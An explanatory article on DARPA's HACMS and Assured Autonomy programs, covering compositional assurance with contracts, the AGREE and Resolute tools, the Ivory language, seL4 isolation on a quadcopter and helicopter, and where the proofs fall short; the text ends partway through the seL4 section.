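# DARPA's HACMS and Assured Autonomy programs as tests of compositional assurance

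## The two programs and the idea of composing guarantees

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) and Assured Autonomy were research programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt software for a small drone, a helicopter and military ground vehicles, mainly to keep attackers from taking control of them. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017 and started in 2018, aimed mainly at safe behaviour in vehicles that rely on machine learning to perceive or steer.

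Both programs drew on formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving, with machine-checked steps, that it has stated properties. A whole vehicle is too complex for one such proof. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), the three managers of HACMS, wrote that the most powerful tools could handle around 100,000 lines of code, and only when used by people with PhD-level expertise. A typical car of the time contained between 30 and 100 embedded computers. A guarantee about the vehicle therefore requires proving properties of its parts and then showing that together they imply the property wanted for the whole. Both programs tested, among other things, whether this can work on real machines.

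### HACMS

Computers inside vehicles, pacemakers and industrial plants were long protected by accident, because few had a network connection and few attackers took an interest in them. Around 2010 it became clear that little of that protection remained. Fisher and colleagues recount how the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage plugged into a car's diagnostic port and found they could replace the software on every computer in the car. A year later they did the same without touching the car. One of their four routes was a doctored song on a CD, which played normally on a PC but ran the attackers' code in the car's player. Another required an average of 128 phone calls to the car's built-in cellular connection.

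DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), the briefing for prospective contractors, explains why the usual security measures for office computers suit vehicles poorly. Virus scanners look for known flaws and can miss new ones. Control systems have tight deadlines and little computing power to spare. A patch may require lengthy re-testing or a recall. Security software also introduces flaws, and by DARPA's count it accounted for a third of all vulnerabilities.

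DARPA wanted software that was free of exploitable errors from the start. The plan was to build tools that would generate code from a formal specification, together with a machine-checkable proof that the code met it. The program's web page, *HACMS*, lists making such proofs "composable" as a key technical challenge, so that engineers could build a high-assurance system out of high-assurance components. Part of the case for trying this in 2012 was that automatic solvers had become much faster. Formal-methods tools turn many questions about software into very long logical formulas for these solvers. On the same machine, the best solver of 2011 solved 80 competition problems in 40 seconds, while the best of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds.

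Work began in August 2012 and ended with a final demonstration in April 2017, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the project page of an Australian research group that supplied operating-system software. DARPA split the program into three phases of 18 months and five technical areas:

- experts on military vehicles
- formal methods for operating systems
- formal methods for control systems
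- integration of the resulting tools and components
- a Red Team of professional attackers

Researchers in the integration area studied composition. They had to find out how to combine components so that the resulting system had the desired safety and security properties, and how to connect components built on different notions of time. The Red Team, which acted as a remote attacker with full knowledge of the design, assessed the vehicles at the start of the program and at the end of each phase.

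The program paired each open research vehicle, which all its researchers could study and modify, with a proprietary or otherwise restricted one, open only to researchers with ties to the organisation behind it. The Air Team had a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. For the ground vehicles, Trustworthy Systems lists a research robot called the GVR-Bot and a self-driving version of the Army's Heavy Equipment Transporter. Researchers developed a technique on the open vehicle, and the restricted vehicle's own experts then applied it to theirs. This was a sensible way to get new methods into military hardware, but it left less public evidence about the restricted vehicles. Anyone can read the quadcopter's code, which the team published under an open-source licence, while outsiders depend much more on participants' reports for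 the helicopter.

### Assured Autonomy

By 2017 DARPA had a different worry, which Sandeep Neema, the manager of the new program, described in its announcement (DARPA, 2017). Engineers had developed safety standards mainly for systems with a human in the loop, he said, and current methods assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service. One alternative is to run an autonomous vehicle for long enough to compare its accident rate with that of human operators. *Assured Autonomy*, Neema's presentation of the program (Neema, 2017), cites a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA thought it offered very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

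Neema gave the example that existing methods can assure a braking system in which a driver presses a pedal and electronics carry the command to the wheels, but not one in which a neural network determines when to brake from camera images. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. The official definition on DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* program page is deliberately broad, covering both classifiers that learn from labelled pictures and controllers that learn to steer by trial and error.

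Researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for learning algorithms, as Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) point out in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. This makes it hard to say what a proof about a learning component should show. Checking every possible input is also infeasible, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values.

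DARPA's answer was "continual assurance", in which engineers would assure the system provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and updating that assurance while the vehicle operated. Neema planned one 18-month phase and two 15-month phases, from May 2018 to April 2022, each with numerical targets. In *Assured Autonomy* (May 2022), DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed William Martin as project lead and still described the program in the present tense.

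The work fell into four technical areas. The first, design for assurance, covered tools for modelling, verifying and simulating systems with learning-enabled components. Its research problems included architectures that preserve stated properties when components are combined. The second covered monitors that enforce safety limits during operation or detect when a vehicle's surroundings have drifted from its training data. The third covered assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or secure, with each claim supported by smaller claims or by evidence. Engineers normally write an assurance case before a system enters service, but Neema wanted dynamic ones that software could re-evaluate as the vehicle moved.

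The fourth area supplied the vehicles. Neema anticipated two platforms, but there were three by the end of the first phase. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes an aircraft with Boeing, an underwater vehicle with Northrop Grumman and an Army ground vehicle. Neema's plan had no separate technical area for hired attackers. The platform teams were to validate the other teams' results by experiment. To keep validation somewhat separate from the work being validated, DARPA barred the platform teams from also working in the other three areas.

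These groups often shared "conditional evidence", Neema's term for the kind of support that learning-enabled components allow. It supports a claim only while some condition holds, and somebody or something has to check that condition during operation.

Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which take in readings such as an intruder's distance, angle and speed and output turning advice. The team assembled 2,662,704 inputs with known correct answers and grouped neighbouring inputs that shared an answer. An automatic solver then tried to prove that the network gave the same answer everywhere in the region around each group. It succeeded for 125 regions, and for another 52 it could rule out only particular wrong answers. A complete proof covers every input in its region, including untested ones. Because the proofs don't cover inputs outside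 the regions, the team proposed run-time guards that would detect such inputs and switch the system to a fail-safe action.

### Contracts and the rule for combining them

To combine results about components, engineers need to state them in a common form, called a contract. A contract specifies what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. A brake's contract might assume a minimum hydraulic pressure and guarantee a maximum stopping distance. If the pressure drops below that minimum, the contract is not broken even if the brake fails to stop the car.

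DARPA described the goal of HACMS in much the same form. The proof was to show that the software met its specification, safety and security policies, and resource limits, provided that the hardware and the environment matched their descriptions.

Compositional verification means proving a claim about a system from the contracts of its components instead of from all their code at once. Let A be what the system as a whole assumes about the outside world and G what its builders want it to guarantee. Component number i has an assumption aᵢ and a guarantee gᵢ, and there are n components. The builders then have to show two things:

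- for every component i: A ∧ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ aᵢ
- for the system: A ∧ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The system's assumption and all the component guarantees must together imply each component's assumption and the system's guarantee. *ReLIC* (2021) counts n + 1 checks, one for each component and one for the whole system. When components depend on each other, the first line could become a circular argument. AGREE, the contract tool of the HACMS Air Team, therefore lets an assumption rest only on guarantees from earlier time steps or from components earlier in a fixed order. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) explains this rule.

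A component can have components of its own, and the same rule then applies one level down. A contract on a component that engineers do not divide further is a leaf contract. Composition cannot establish it, so someone has to prove or test the component itself. AGREE assumes leaf contracts are true, according to *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016), and engineers verify them with other tools. If engineers make a mistake when translating a contract by hand into a property of the code, the proof about the whole system can be wrong even though every step AGREE carried out was right.

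The combining step can take very little computing time. Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to a NASA design for an airliner with four flight computers that cross-check one another. On a laptop, the tool took 7 seconds to prove the top-level contract from those of the four computers, and 115 seconds to prove a flight computer's contract from those of its parts. It was this fast because it analyzed the contracts and not the flight code.

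The same study shows how a proved guarantee can be weaker than the original requirement. One requirement was that the aircraft keep a certain level of handling quality after two simultaneous failures. Handling quality is rated by how easy a pilot finds the aircraft to fly, a subjective judgment that a solver can't work with. So the team instead proved that the average of the signals to each actuator stays within fixed bounds, however many units fail. The team calls this property necessary for the original requirement, but it is far from sufficient, because an aircraft can receive bounded signals and still be hard to fly.

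### A worked example

A hypothetical robot with two components has an obstacle in front of it. The true distance to the obstacle is d, and the perception component reports a distance r. The system's assumption A is that the robot operates in daylight.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | daylight | a report at every time step, with r within 0.5 m of d |
| Planner | a report at every time step | r stays at 2 m or more |
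| Whole robot | daylight | d stays at 1.5 m or more |

The three checks, one for each component and one for the whole robot, don't require looking inside either component. Perception's assumption holds because it is the same as the system's. The planner's assumption follows from perception's guarantee. For the whole robot, the reported distance is at least 2 m and the true distance can be at most 0.5 m less, so d ≥ 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 m.

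Suppose perception reports 4 m when the obstacle is 1 m away. The planner has no reason to move the robot, and its guarantee still holds because 4 is more than 2. But the true distance is 1 m, so the robot's guarantee is false. The arithmetic is still correct, but its conclusion depends on both component guarantees, and perception's has failed. If the error is known only to stay below some number e, the formula becomes d ≥ 2 − e, which no longer rules out a collision once e reaches 2 m. The robot may well stay safe anyway, for example if perception reports obstacles as closer than they are, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect that.

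If perception failed because night had fallen, it did not violate its contract, which covered only daylight, and a light sensor could have warned that the proof no longer applied. But if the network misjudged an unfamiliar object at noon, the leaf contract was false from the start, and a light sensor would not have detected the problem. Checking the 0.5 m bound directly while the robot drives is harder because it requires a second source for the true distance, which the robot relies on perception to estimate. If perception is a neural network, most of the difficulty is in this one line of the table.

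Something similar happened with CompCert, a real compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Its author proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the code. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in all, some of them in CompCert. Those were in an unverified front end and in the hardware model, both of which the proof assumed to be correct. In the verified middle part, about six CPU-years of testing found none of the errors that Regehr's team had found in every other compiler.

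"Verified" and "assured" can therefore mean quite different things for a quadcopter, a truck and an underwater vehicle. The useful questions for each vehicle are exactly what the team established, which assumptions the result depends on, and who, if anyone, checked those assumptions.

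## How the quadcopter's software was specified, written and built

The SMACCMcopter, the HACMS Air Team's open research vehicle, began as an ArduCopter, a hobbyist drone whose software was a single program with no protection against attackers. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team spent the first six months moving it to a slightly more powerful processor and splitting the software into separate tasks, then replaced the old code piece by piece. The drone is named after the Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models (SMACCM) project, which also covered Boeing's helicopter and cost 18 million dollars over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems.

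In Phase 1 the drone had a single processor. By the end of the program it had a flight computer, which read the sensors and drove the motors, and a mission computer, which handled a camera and the radio link to the ground station.

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, present the case for this software as a chain of four claims:

- **The architecture model is correct.** The design, meaning the components and the connections between them, has the required security properties.
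- **The components are correct.** Each one satisfies its contract and contains no flaw that an attacker could exploit.
- **Execution matches the model.** Tasks run when the model specifies, and data flows only along the connections in the model.
- **The built system matches the model.** The program loaded onto the drone keeps the properties that the team established for the design and the components.

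The team used different tools for each claim, and the strength of the evidence varies a good deal between them.

### Requirements

The team drew its requirements from public catalogues of known attacks and common software weaknesses. One requirement was that the drone execute only well-formed commands from the ground station. Another was that it switch to a behaviour chosen in advance if the radio link fails.

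Two assumptions limit these requirements. The team assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the drone, because a military operator might have a reason to do so. An attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity therefore has the same power, and Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward defence against this. The team also assumed that attackers can always jam the radio or flood it with messages, so nobody can guarantee that a command arrives. The team could still require the drone to reject unauthorised commands, and to execute authorised ones promptly as long as nobody is blocking the link.

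### Checking the design with AGREE

The team described the drone in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an industry standard for embedded systems. An AADL model lists the processors, memories and data buses, the software tasks that run on them, and every connection between tasks. It omits the code inside each task, which keeps the model small enough to analyse. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model of the full flight software had over 7,000 lines and 35 tasks, compared with more than 50,000 lines of C in the software itself.

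Engineers attach contracts to the components in this model, and AGREE tries to prove that each parent's contract follows from those of its children. As *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) explains, AGREE translates the model into Lustre, a language for systems that run in discrete time steps. It then passes the result to a model checker such as JKind, which searches for a proof using an automatic solver.

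A simplified example, based on a check that the team ran for the helicopter, illustrates the method. Several ground stations may ask to control a drone, and a list specifies which of them have permission. The software has two components:

- The access component guarantees that it admits only stations on the list.
- The command component guarantees that nobody is in control at the start, and that control passes only to a station that the access component has just admitted.

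The parent contract is that any station in control is on the list. JKind can prove this by induction. At the first time step no station is in control, so the contract holds. If the contract holds at one step, any station in control at the next step either was already in control, and so was on the list, or has just taken over, in which case the access component admitted it from the list. The contract therefore holds at every step.

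This argument works only if the list stays the same. If an operator can remove a station during the flight, the proof fails and AGREE returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the contract. Here, a station would gain control, the operator would remove it from the list, and the station would still be in control. The engineers can then either change the design so that removal also ends control, or add the assumption that the list is fixed before take-off. For the helicopter, the operators settled permissions at the start of the mission.

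*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a slide deck from Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that led the Air Team, compares this method with analysing a whole system at once, using a medical infusion pump as the example. One requirement was that no drug flow when the reservoir is empty. Analysing the pump as a single model took over an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties. The compositional analysis finished in 4 minutes and 33 seconds.

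AGREE assumes that the leaf contracts hold. Cofer and colleagues name two kinds of evidence for them, model checking and testing with sufficient code coverage, but don't report how many contracts each one supported. A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, so any proof that relies on a tested contract may not hold for other inputs.

### Tracing a command to the motors with Resolute

The team built a tool called Resolute for security questions that are mainly about routes through the system, such as whether a message can reach the motors without passing a security check. Resolute generates an assurance case from the AADL model. Engineers write general rules about what is enough to support a claim, and Resolute applies them to every relevant component and connection and arranges the resulting claims in a tree. When the design changes, the engineers can regenerate the tree to keep the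 argument up to date.

Consider the claim that the drone executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. Messages from the ground station pass through a component called Decrypt, so the claim divides into two parts. One is that only the ground station can produce messages that Decrypt accepts, which depends on the encryption. The other is that Motor Control, the task that commands the motors, receives nothing that has bypassed Decrypt. Gacek and colleagues wrote two rules for this part:

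- A component receives only decrypted messages if every connection into it carries either sensor data or only decrypted messages.
- A connection carries only decrypted messages if nothing can alter the data on the way, and if its source is either Decrypt or a component that itself receives only decrypted messages.

On a simplified model of the drone, Resolute works backwards from the motors:

1. Motor Control receives its commands from Stability and Navigation, the component that keeps the drone level and on course.
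2. Stability and Navigation has two inputs. One carries sensor data, which the rules allow. The other comes from the component that interprets commands.
3. That component receives its messages from Decrypt, so the search ends there.

Three kinds of claim remain at the bottom of the tree, and each needs support from outside the architecture model.

| Claim at the bottom | What it depends on |
|---|---|
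| Only the ground station can send messages that pass Decrypt | sound encryption, a secret key and correct code in Decrypt |
| The connections deliver data without alteration | the operating system, the code that carries messages and the protection of memory |
| The sensor connection carries only sensor data | correct labelling in the model and a sensor driver that works as described |

Gacek and colleagues give two alternative rules for memory protection. A process is protected if it runs on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that it keeps programs apart. Otherwise, every process that shares the same physical memory has to be memory-safe, meaning it reads and writes only the memory meant for it. To apply the seL4 rule, Resolute only looks up the operating system's name in the model, and the kernel's proof is a separate piece of work.

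The rules also don't fully establish that a command is "unmodified", because they count everything a component sends as clean if everything it received was clean. If a bug in Stability and Navigation turned a valid command to climb into a command to descend, the tree would look the same, because the rules track what can influence the motors without checking what each component does with its input. Ruling out that bug requires a contract on the component and evidence that the code satisfies it.

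Gacek and colleagues also ran the same rules on a model with an added radio receiver that lets a safety pilot send commands directly to Stability and Navigation. Resolute marked the claim as failed and showed the connection responsible. The check is useful because such a radio is sensible on a test flight, and it is easy to forget that it bypasses the encryption. The engineers then have to remove the radio or weaken the claim to allow for it. *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs*, by Hickey, Pike and colleagues, includes a diagram of this drone's autopilot with an input for a safety pilot's radio beside the encrypted link, so the choice applied to the actual drone.

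Most of the rules carried over when the team moved from the simplified model to the real one, which had seven times as many software components. But data in the real design could flow in loops, and tracing messages backwards around a loop never ends. The team therefore wrote new rules that trace messages forwards. These rules collect every component a message could reach before it passes through Decrypt, then check that the set is complete and that no component in it has access to Motor Control.

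Resolute guarantees only that the argument follows from the rules. Users can write any rules, including bad ones, and Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the assurance case still depends on expert review.

### Writing the components in Ivory

Engineers usually write software for small embedded computers in C or C++, which give close control over memory but do little to prevent mistakes. A typical mistake is a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. The doctored song used to take over a car in 2011 exploited a buffer overflow.

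Galois, a US software company that specialises in formal methods, designed a language called Ivory to rule out such errors. Ivory is embedded in Haskell, a general-purpose language with a strict type system. A programmer writes a Haskell program that generates C code when it runs. Haskell's type checker enforces Ivory's rules before the program runs, so it rejects most unsafe programs before they generate any C. For example, an array of ten items has its own type of index, which can only take the values 0 to 9, so a programmer cannot index past the end of the array.

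Ivory leaves out or restricts many features of C:

| Feature of C | Ivory's rule | Error this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer arithmetic and unchecked array access | no pointer arithmetic, and arrays of fixed length | reading or writing outside the intended memory |
| Null pointers | ordinary references always point to something | following a pointer to nowhere |
| Requesting memory while the program runs | no allocation from the general memory pool | running out of memory, or using it after releasing it |
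| Returning a pointer to a function's temporary data | a type error | reading memory that now holds something else |
| Unions, untyped pointers and unsafe conversions | not available | treating one kind of data as another |
| Loops of any length | a constant upper limit, except for tasks meant to run forever | a calculation that never finishes |
| Number types whose size depends on the processor | only types with a fixed size | different results on different machines |

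The last rule came from experience. When Galois moved parts of the old ArduPilot code from an 8-bit processor to a 32-bit one, its engineers found hidden assumptions about the size of numbers.

The restrictions did not make the work slow. Hickey and colleagues report that Galois spent about 14 engineer-months on Ivory and a companion language, and another 22 on the autopilot, called SMACCMPilot. Haskell helped because programmers could use it to generate repetitive low-level code from a short description. For example, the team described the filters that estimate the drone's position and motion in terms of linear algebra, and generated C nearly identical to what a careful programmer would have written by hand.

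Ivory's type checker does not prevent a program from dividing by zero or producing a number too large for its type, and in C the result of either may be undefined. The Ivory compiler therefore inserts checks, and the programmer decides what happens when one fails. In 2014 SMACCMPilot contained about 2,500 such checks that the compiler could not resolve at compile time. Galois hoped to prove that none would ever fail, and tried a model checker called CBMC on the generated code. This worked only partly, because the program became too large to check as a whole, many checks depended on assumptions about what the hardware would deliver, and some involved arithmetic that CBMC could not decide.

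Ivory programs can also call ordinary C code, but the type system guarantees nothing about that code. In 2014 the autopilot still used a 10,000-line C++ library from the ArduPilot project to combine readings from the motion sensors. Galois planned to replace the library, and by the end of the program the team had rewritten all the drone's flight-control functions in Ivory.

Hickey and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a proof of Ivory's memory safety was still in progress, and that the Ivory compiler offered less assurance than CompCert, the verified C compiler. A year later, *Guilt Free Ivory*, by Elliott, Pike and colleagues, reported a proof about a mathematical model of the language. The proof shows that a well-typed program never gets stuck at an operation with no defined meaning (progress) and remains well-typed after each step (preservation). Together, these properties imply that a well-typed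 program never makes an invalid memory access.

Doing the proof also exposed minor bugs in the way Galois had built Ivory's rules into Haskell, so the team had already been using rules that contained mistakes. The theorem covers only the model of the language, not the program that translates Ivory into C or the conventional compiler that turns the C into machine code.

### Connecting, running and building the tasks

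Safe components still need code to start them, pass messages between them and divide the processor's time among them. At first Galois wrote this connecting code by hand in C, which brought back the kinds of mistake Ivory was meant to prevent. So the company added Tower, an extension of Ivory in which programmers declare tasks and the channels between them. The Tower compiler generates the connecting code and rejects any channel whose two ends have different data types. By 2014 SMACCMPilot had 30 tasks and 47 channels.

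Tower also uses the same description to generate an AADL model for AGREE and Resolute to analyse. Engineers therefore don't have to draw the architecture a second time or update the model by hand when a programmer adds a task. But the analysis depends on Tower exporting the model correctly. If Tower left out a connection, the engineers could prove a safety property of the model that the drone itself lacked.

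The flight computer's tasks ran on eChronos, a small real-time operating system from Trustworthy Systems. Such a system schedules tasks so that urgent ones, such as correcting the drone's tilt, run on time. Trustworthy Systems dates the drone's first demonstration with eChronos to January 2014 and a model-checking proof of "code-level properties" to February 2014. Cofer and colleagues call eChronos formally verified, but it does not isolate tasks from one another. It runs on simple processors without memory protection, so the hardware cannot stop a faulty task from overwriting another task's data.

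On the flight computer, the claim that data flows only along the modelled connections depends heavily on the tasks being memory-safe. Memory-safe tasks cannot corrupt each other by accident, but a single unsafe component weakens the argument for the whole computer, as the old C++ library did in 2014. The mission computer had better hardware and ran seL4, which can contain a misbehaving program.

The last tool in the chain, Trusted Build, turns the architecture model and the components into the finished software. It generates the operating system's configuration, the task priorities and schedule, and the code the tasks use to communicate. It can build software from the same model for eChronos, seL4, Linux or VxWorks, a commercial operating system that Boeing used on the helicopter's flight computer.

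Most of Trusted Build has no formal proof behind it. Cofer and colleagues report one exception, a machine-checked proof of the code that carries messages between programs on seL4, but it did not apply to the flight computer, which ran eChronos. Automatic generation prevents the copying errors that people make when they configure a system by hand. But if Trusted Build gave a task the wrong priority or connected it to the wrong channel, AGREE and Resolute would not detect the error, because they check only the model, not the finished program.

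### What the team proved in Phase 1

The Air Team delivered the first rebuilt drone 16 months into the program. It could stabilise itself and hold its altitude and heading, and it had about 80% of the original's ability to fly between GPS waypoints. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team proved about the whole system, assuming that the hardware works correctly and that the attacker has no physical access to the drone.

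| Property | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| The software is memory-safe | the compilers translate correctly, and any code from outside Ivory is safe too |
| The drone drops every message that is unauthenticated or malformed | the encryption is sound and the key is secret |
| The motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the drone | the message gets through, which jamming can prevent |

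Memory safety makes a large family of attacks impossible, but the word "proved" overstates the evidence for this version of the drone. When Galois described the autopilot in 2014, after the delivery, the proof about Ivory was unfinished and the C++ library, which Ivory's type system could not have covered, was still in place. Fisher and colleagues also list completing the formal architecture model as a Phase 3 achievement. The evidence for the Phase 1 drone was much better than for an ordinary autopilot, but it did not include a single machine-checked proof running from the design to the machine code.

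The second property restricts who can send the drone commands. Before the rebuild, anyone nearby with the right equipment could do so. Afterwards, an attacker needed valid credentials, and even then could send only the fairly small set of messages the drone expected.

The third is a liveness property, meaning it requires that something good eventually happens. It rules out a drone that stays secure by ignoring every command. But it sets no deadline, so a drone that took an hour to obey a command to land would still satisfy it. The team's own requirement was stronger, since it called for commands to be executed in a timely fashion. Showing that the drone meets that requirement also takes evidence about scheduling and running times.

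None of the three properties concerns whether a valid command is harmful. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues argue in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) that this leaves the design open to attackers who send harmful commands in the correct form, such as a disgruntled employee at the ground station. Researchers could open an ArduPilot drone's parachute while it was climbing, although the documentation forbids this.

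They also describe a subtler case on PX4, another popular autopilot. PX4 lets the ground station change the drone's control settings in flight, and checks each new value against a permitted range. The maximum pitch rate is normally set to 220 degrees per second, but PX4 accepts anything up to 1,800. When two other pitch settings were high, raising this limit to 221 was enough to crash the drone. An attacker could therefore bring it down with a series of commands that are each allowed.

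SMACCMPilot similarly kept 57 variables that several tasks shared, most of them control settings that commands over the radio link could change. This is technically consistent with the proof, because the team had decided from the start that an authorised user could crash the drone. That decision is defensible for a military drone with a trusted operator, but it would be a poor assumption for a delivery drone whose ground station runs on an office computer. Amorim and colleagues propose adding a run-time monitor that checks commands against rules about their order and values, while seL4 stops compromised software from bypassing the monitor.

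### The 80,000 lines of high-assurance code

Fisher and colleagues report that the Phase 1 drone had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code, but this does not mean that every line was proved correct.

Much of the autopilot's code was generated. In 2014 Hickey and colleagues counted 48,000 lines of C, which were generated from 23,000 lines of Ivory. Of the Ivory lines, 10,000 were the application itself and 3,000 supported the circuit board. A program had generated the other 10,000, which packed and unpacked radio messages.

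For most of this code, "high-assurance" meant memory-safe by construction. The team had not proved it functionally correct, which would mean that it always does what its specification requires. A memory-safe controller can still tilt the drone left when it should tilt right. Ruling that out requires writing down what the controller should do and then proving or testing that it does, which takes far more work. Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years for only about 10,000 lines of C, while Galois built the whole autopilot in less than two.

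This was a reasonable trade because HACMS was mainly about attackers, who depend heavily on the memory errors that Ivory eliminates. An easy guarantee across nearly all of the code probably did more for the drone's security than a laborious one for a small part would have. The Red Team then spent six weeks trying to break into the Phase 1 drone over the radio and failed.

Some public descriptions claimed more than the proofs established. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying that the team had "proofs of correctness" that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. The project's final report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), makes the more careful claim of provable security against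 "many classes of cyber-attack". Slides by Galois (2013), from when the autopilot was nearly finished, describe it as "a high(er)-assurance autopilot", which is about right for the Phase 1 drone.

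## How a verified kernel isolated the helicopter's components

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself, although a safety pilot sat on board during tests and could take over. It already had a lot of working software when HACMS began. The aim was to rearrange that software so that much of it could fail without endangering the aircraft, rather than replace it all as the quadcopter team did with their drone's software.

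At the start, according to Cofer and colleagues, the helicopter had separate mission and flight computers, like the final quadcopter. The mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. The flight computer ran 20,000 lines of C in a fixed cycle that repeated 50 times a second.

The mission software was a single application, so a flaw in the camera code could give an attacker access to the code that sent instructions to the flight computer. Proving the whole application correct was unrealistic because it was about ten times the size of seL4, the verified kernel on the quadcopter's mission computer. Even then, the proof would have depended on Linux, which is far larger.

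The team therefore ran the helicopter's components on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory, scheduling and communication between programs. Its developers proved that it can enforce isolation, meaning that a component can affect others only through the channels the design allows.

### Retrofitting the mission computer

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a slightly simplified version of the retrofit in four steps.

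Boeing's engineers first moved the whole application, together with Linux, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, so the old software ran as before. This made the next step possible but added no security, because an attacker who broke into the application still controlled all of it.

The engineers then split the application between two virtual machines, each with its own copy of Linux. One handled the ground station and the other camera-based navigation. A separate component gave both access to the network. Splitting software further makes isolation stronger, but it takes more engineering and slows the system down because the pieces must exchange more messages.

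In the third step, the engineers replaced the ground-station virtual machine with native components, which run directly on seL4 without Linux. These components handled communications, encryption and mission management. The change removed a great deal of code that an attacker might exploit. The camera and WiFi software stayed in a Linux virtual machine because the benefit of rewriting it did not justify the effort.

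The last step was to work out what the new arrangement implied about the mission computer as a whole. The components differed in the evidence available for them and in the harm they could do.

| Component | Evidence for it | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Communications, encryption and mission manager | written in Ivory, so memory-safe, but not proved to do the right thing | potentially send false commands, so the argument relies on these components |
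| Network | ordinary C, carefully written, with some existing library code | insert or change packets, but not forge a command, because the traffic is encrypted |
| Camera and WiFi | none, and the team expected it to have flaws | send false data to the mission manager |

According to Trustworthy Systems, seL4 was running on the helicopter's hardware by March 2014, and the helicopter first flew with it in July 2015. Fisher and colleagues report that flight tests came 18 months earlier than planned, and that the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

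Engineers from Boeing's defence business and research division did most of the re-engineering. The other HACMS partners supplied the kernel, the tools, some components and some support. This is good evidence that engineers can use a verified kernel without knowing how to verify one, though it is weaker evidence about companies that cannot call on the kernel's developers for help.

### Why the camera software could stay unverified

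An attacker with complete control of the camera's virtual machine, including its copy of Linux, still can't change the helicopter's route in the mission manager's memory, because seL4 gives the virtual machine no access to that memory. The attacker can't access the encryption key for the same reason, and can't send a command directly to the flight computer because the design includes no channel for it.

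The attacker can still send false data to the mission manager through the channel the camera software normally uses to send its results, so the mission manager has to check whatever it receives. The Red Team later tested this arrangement in flight, starting from inside the camera's virtual machine.

Each virtual machine also needs a monitor, a program that imitates the computer's hardware. The monitor is complicated, but seL4 restricts it the same way it restricts the software inside the virtual machine. If the monitor fails, that virtual machine fails too, but the other components keep running.

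The quadcopter's mission computer used a similar design, in which only the encryption component was connected to the driver for the flight computer's network. Klein and colleagues therefore didn't need to know anything about the camera software to argue that only authenticated commands would reach the flight computer. The argument assumed that seL4 enforced the boundaries and that the encryption component worked correctly.

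### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object in the kernel, such as a thread or a page of memory, combined with a set of rights over that object. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a program cannot invent one. To stop another program's thread, for example, a program must hold a capability for that thread. Components exchange messages through a kernel object called an endpoint, for which one component holds the right to send and the other the right to receive.

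The central proof concerns functional correctness. If A is the kernel's specification and C is its code, the theorem is:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right, so the code never does anything the specification rules out. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the two stages of the proof, from the specification to a detailed design and from the design to the C code. A later proof connected the C code to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes handling a request.

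Verifying the kernel also revealed many errors that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the design, but many of the errors found during the project could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

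A kernel that correctly implements a bad specification is still insecure. The team therefore proved three security properties of the specification, which carry over to the code. Each property is defined relative to a policy, a graph showing which rights each component has over the others.

Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more rights than the policy allows. If the system's current state conforms to the policy, every later state will too.

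Integrity means that a component can change only what the policy allows it to change. If component X may only send messages to component Y, then whatever code X runs, it can change only its own data, Y's message buffer and whether Y is waiting or running.

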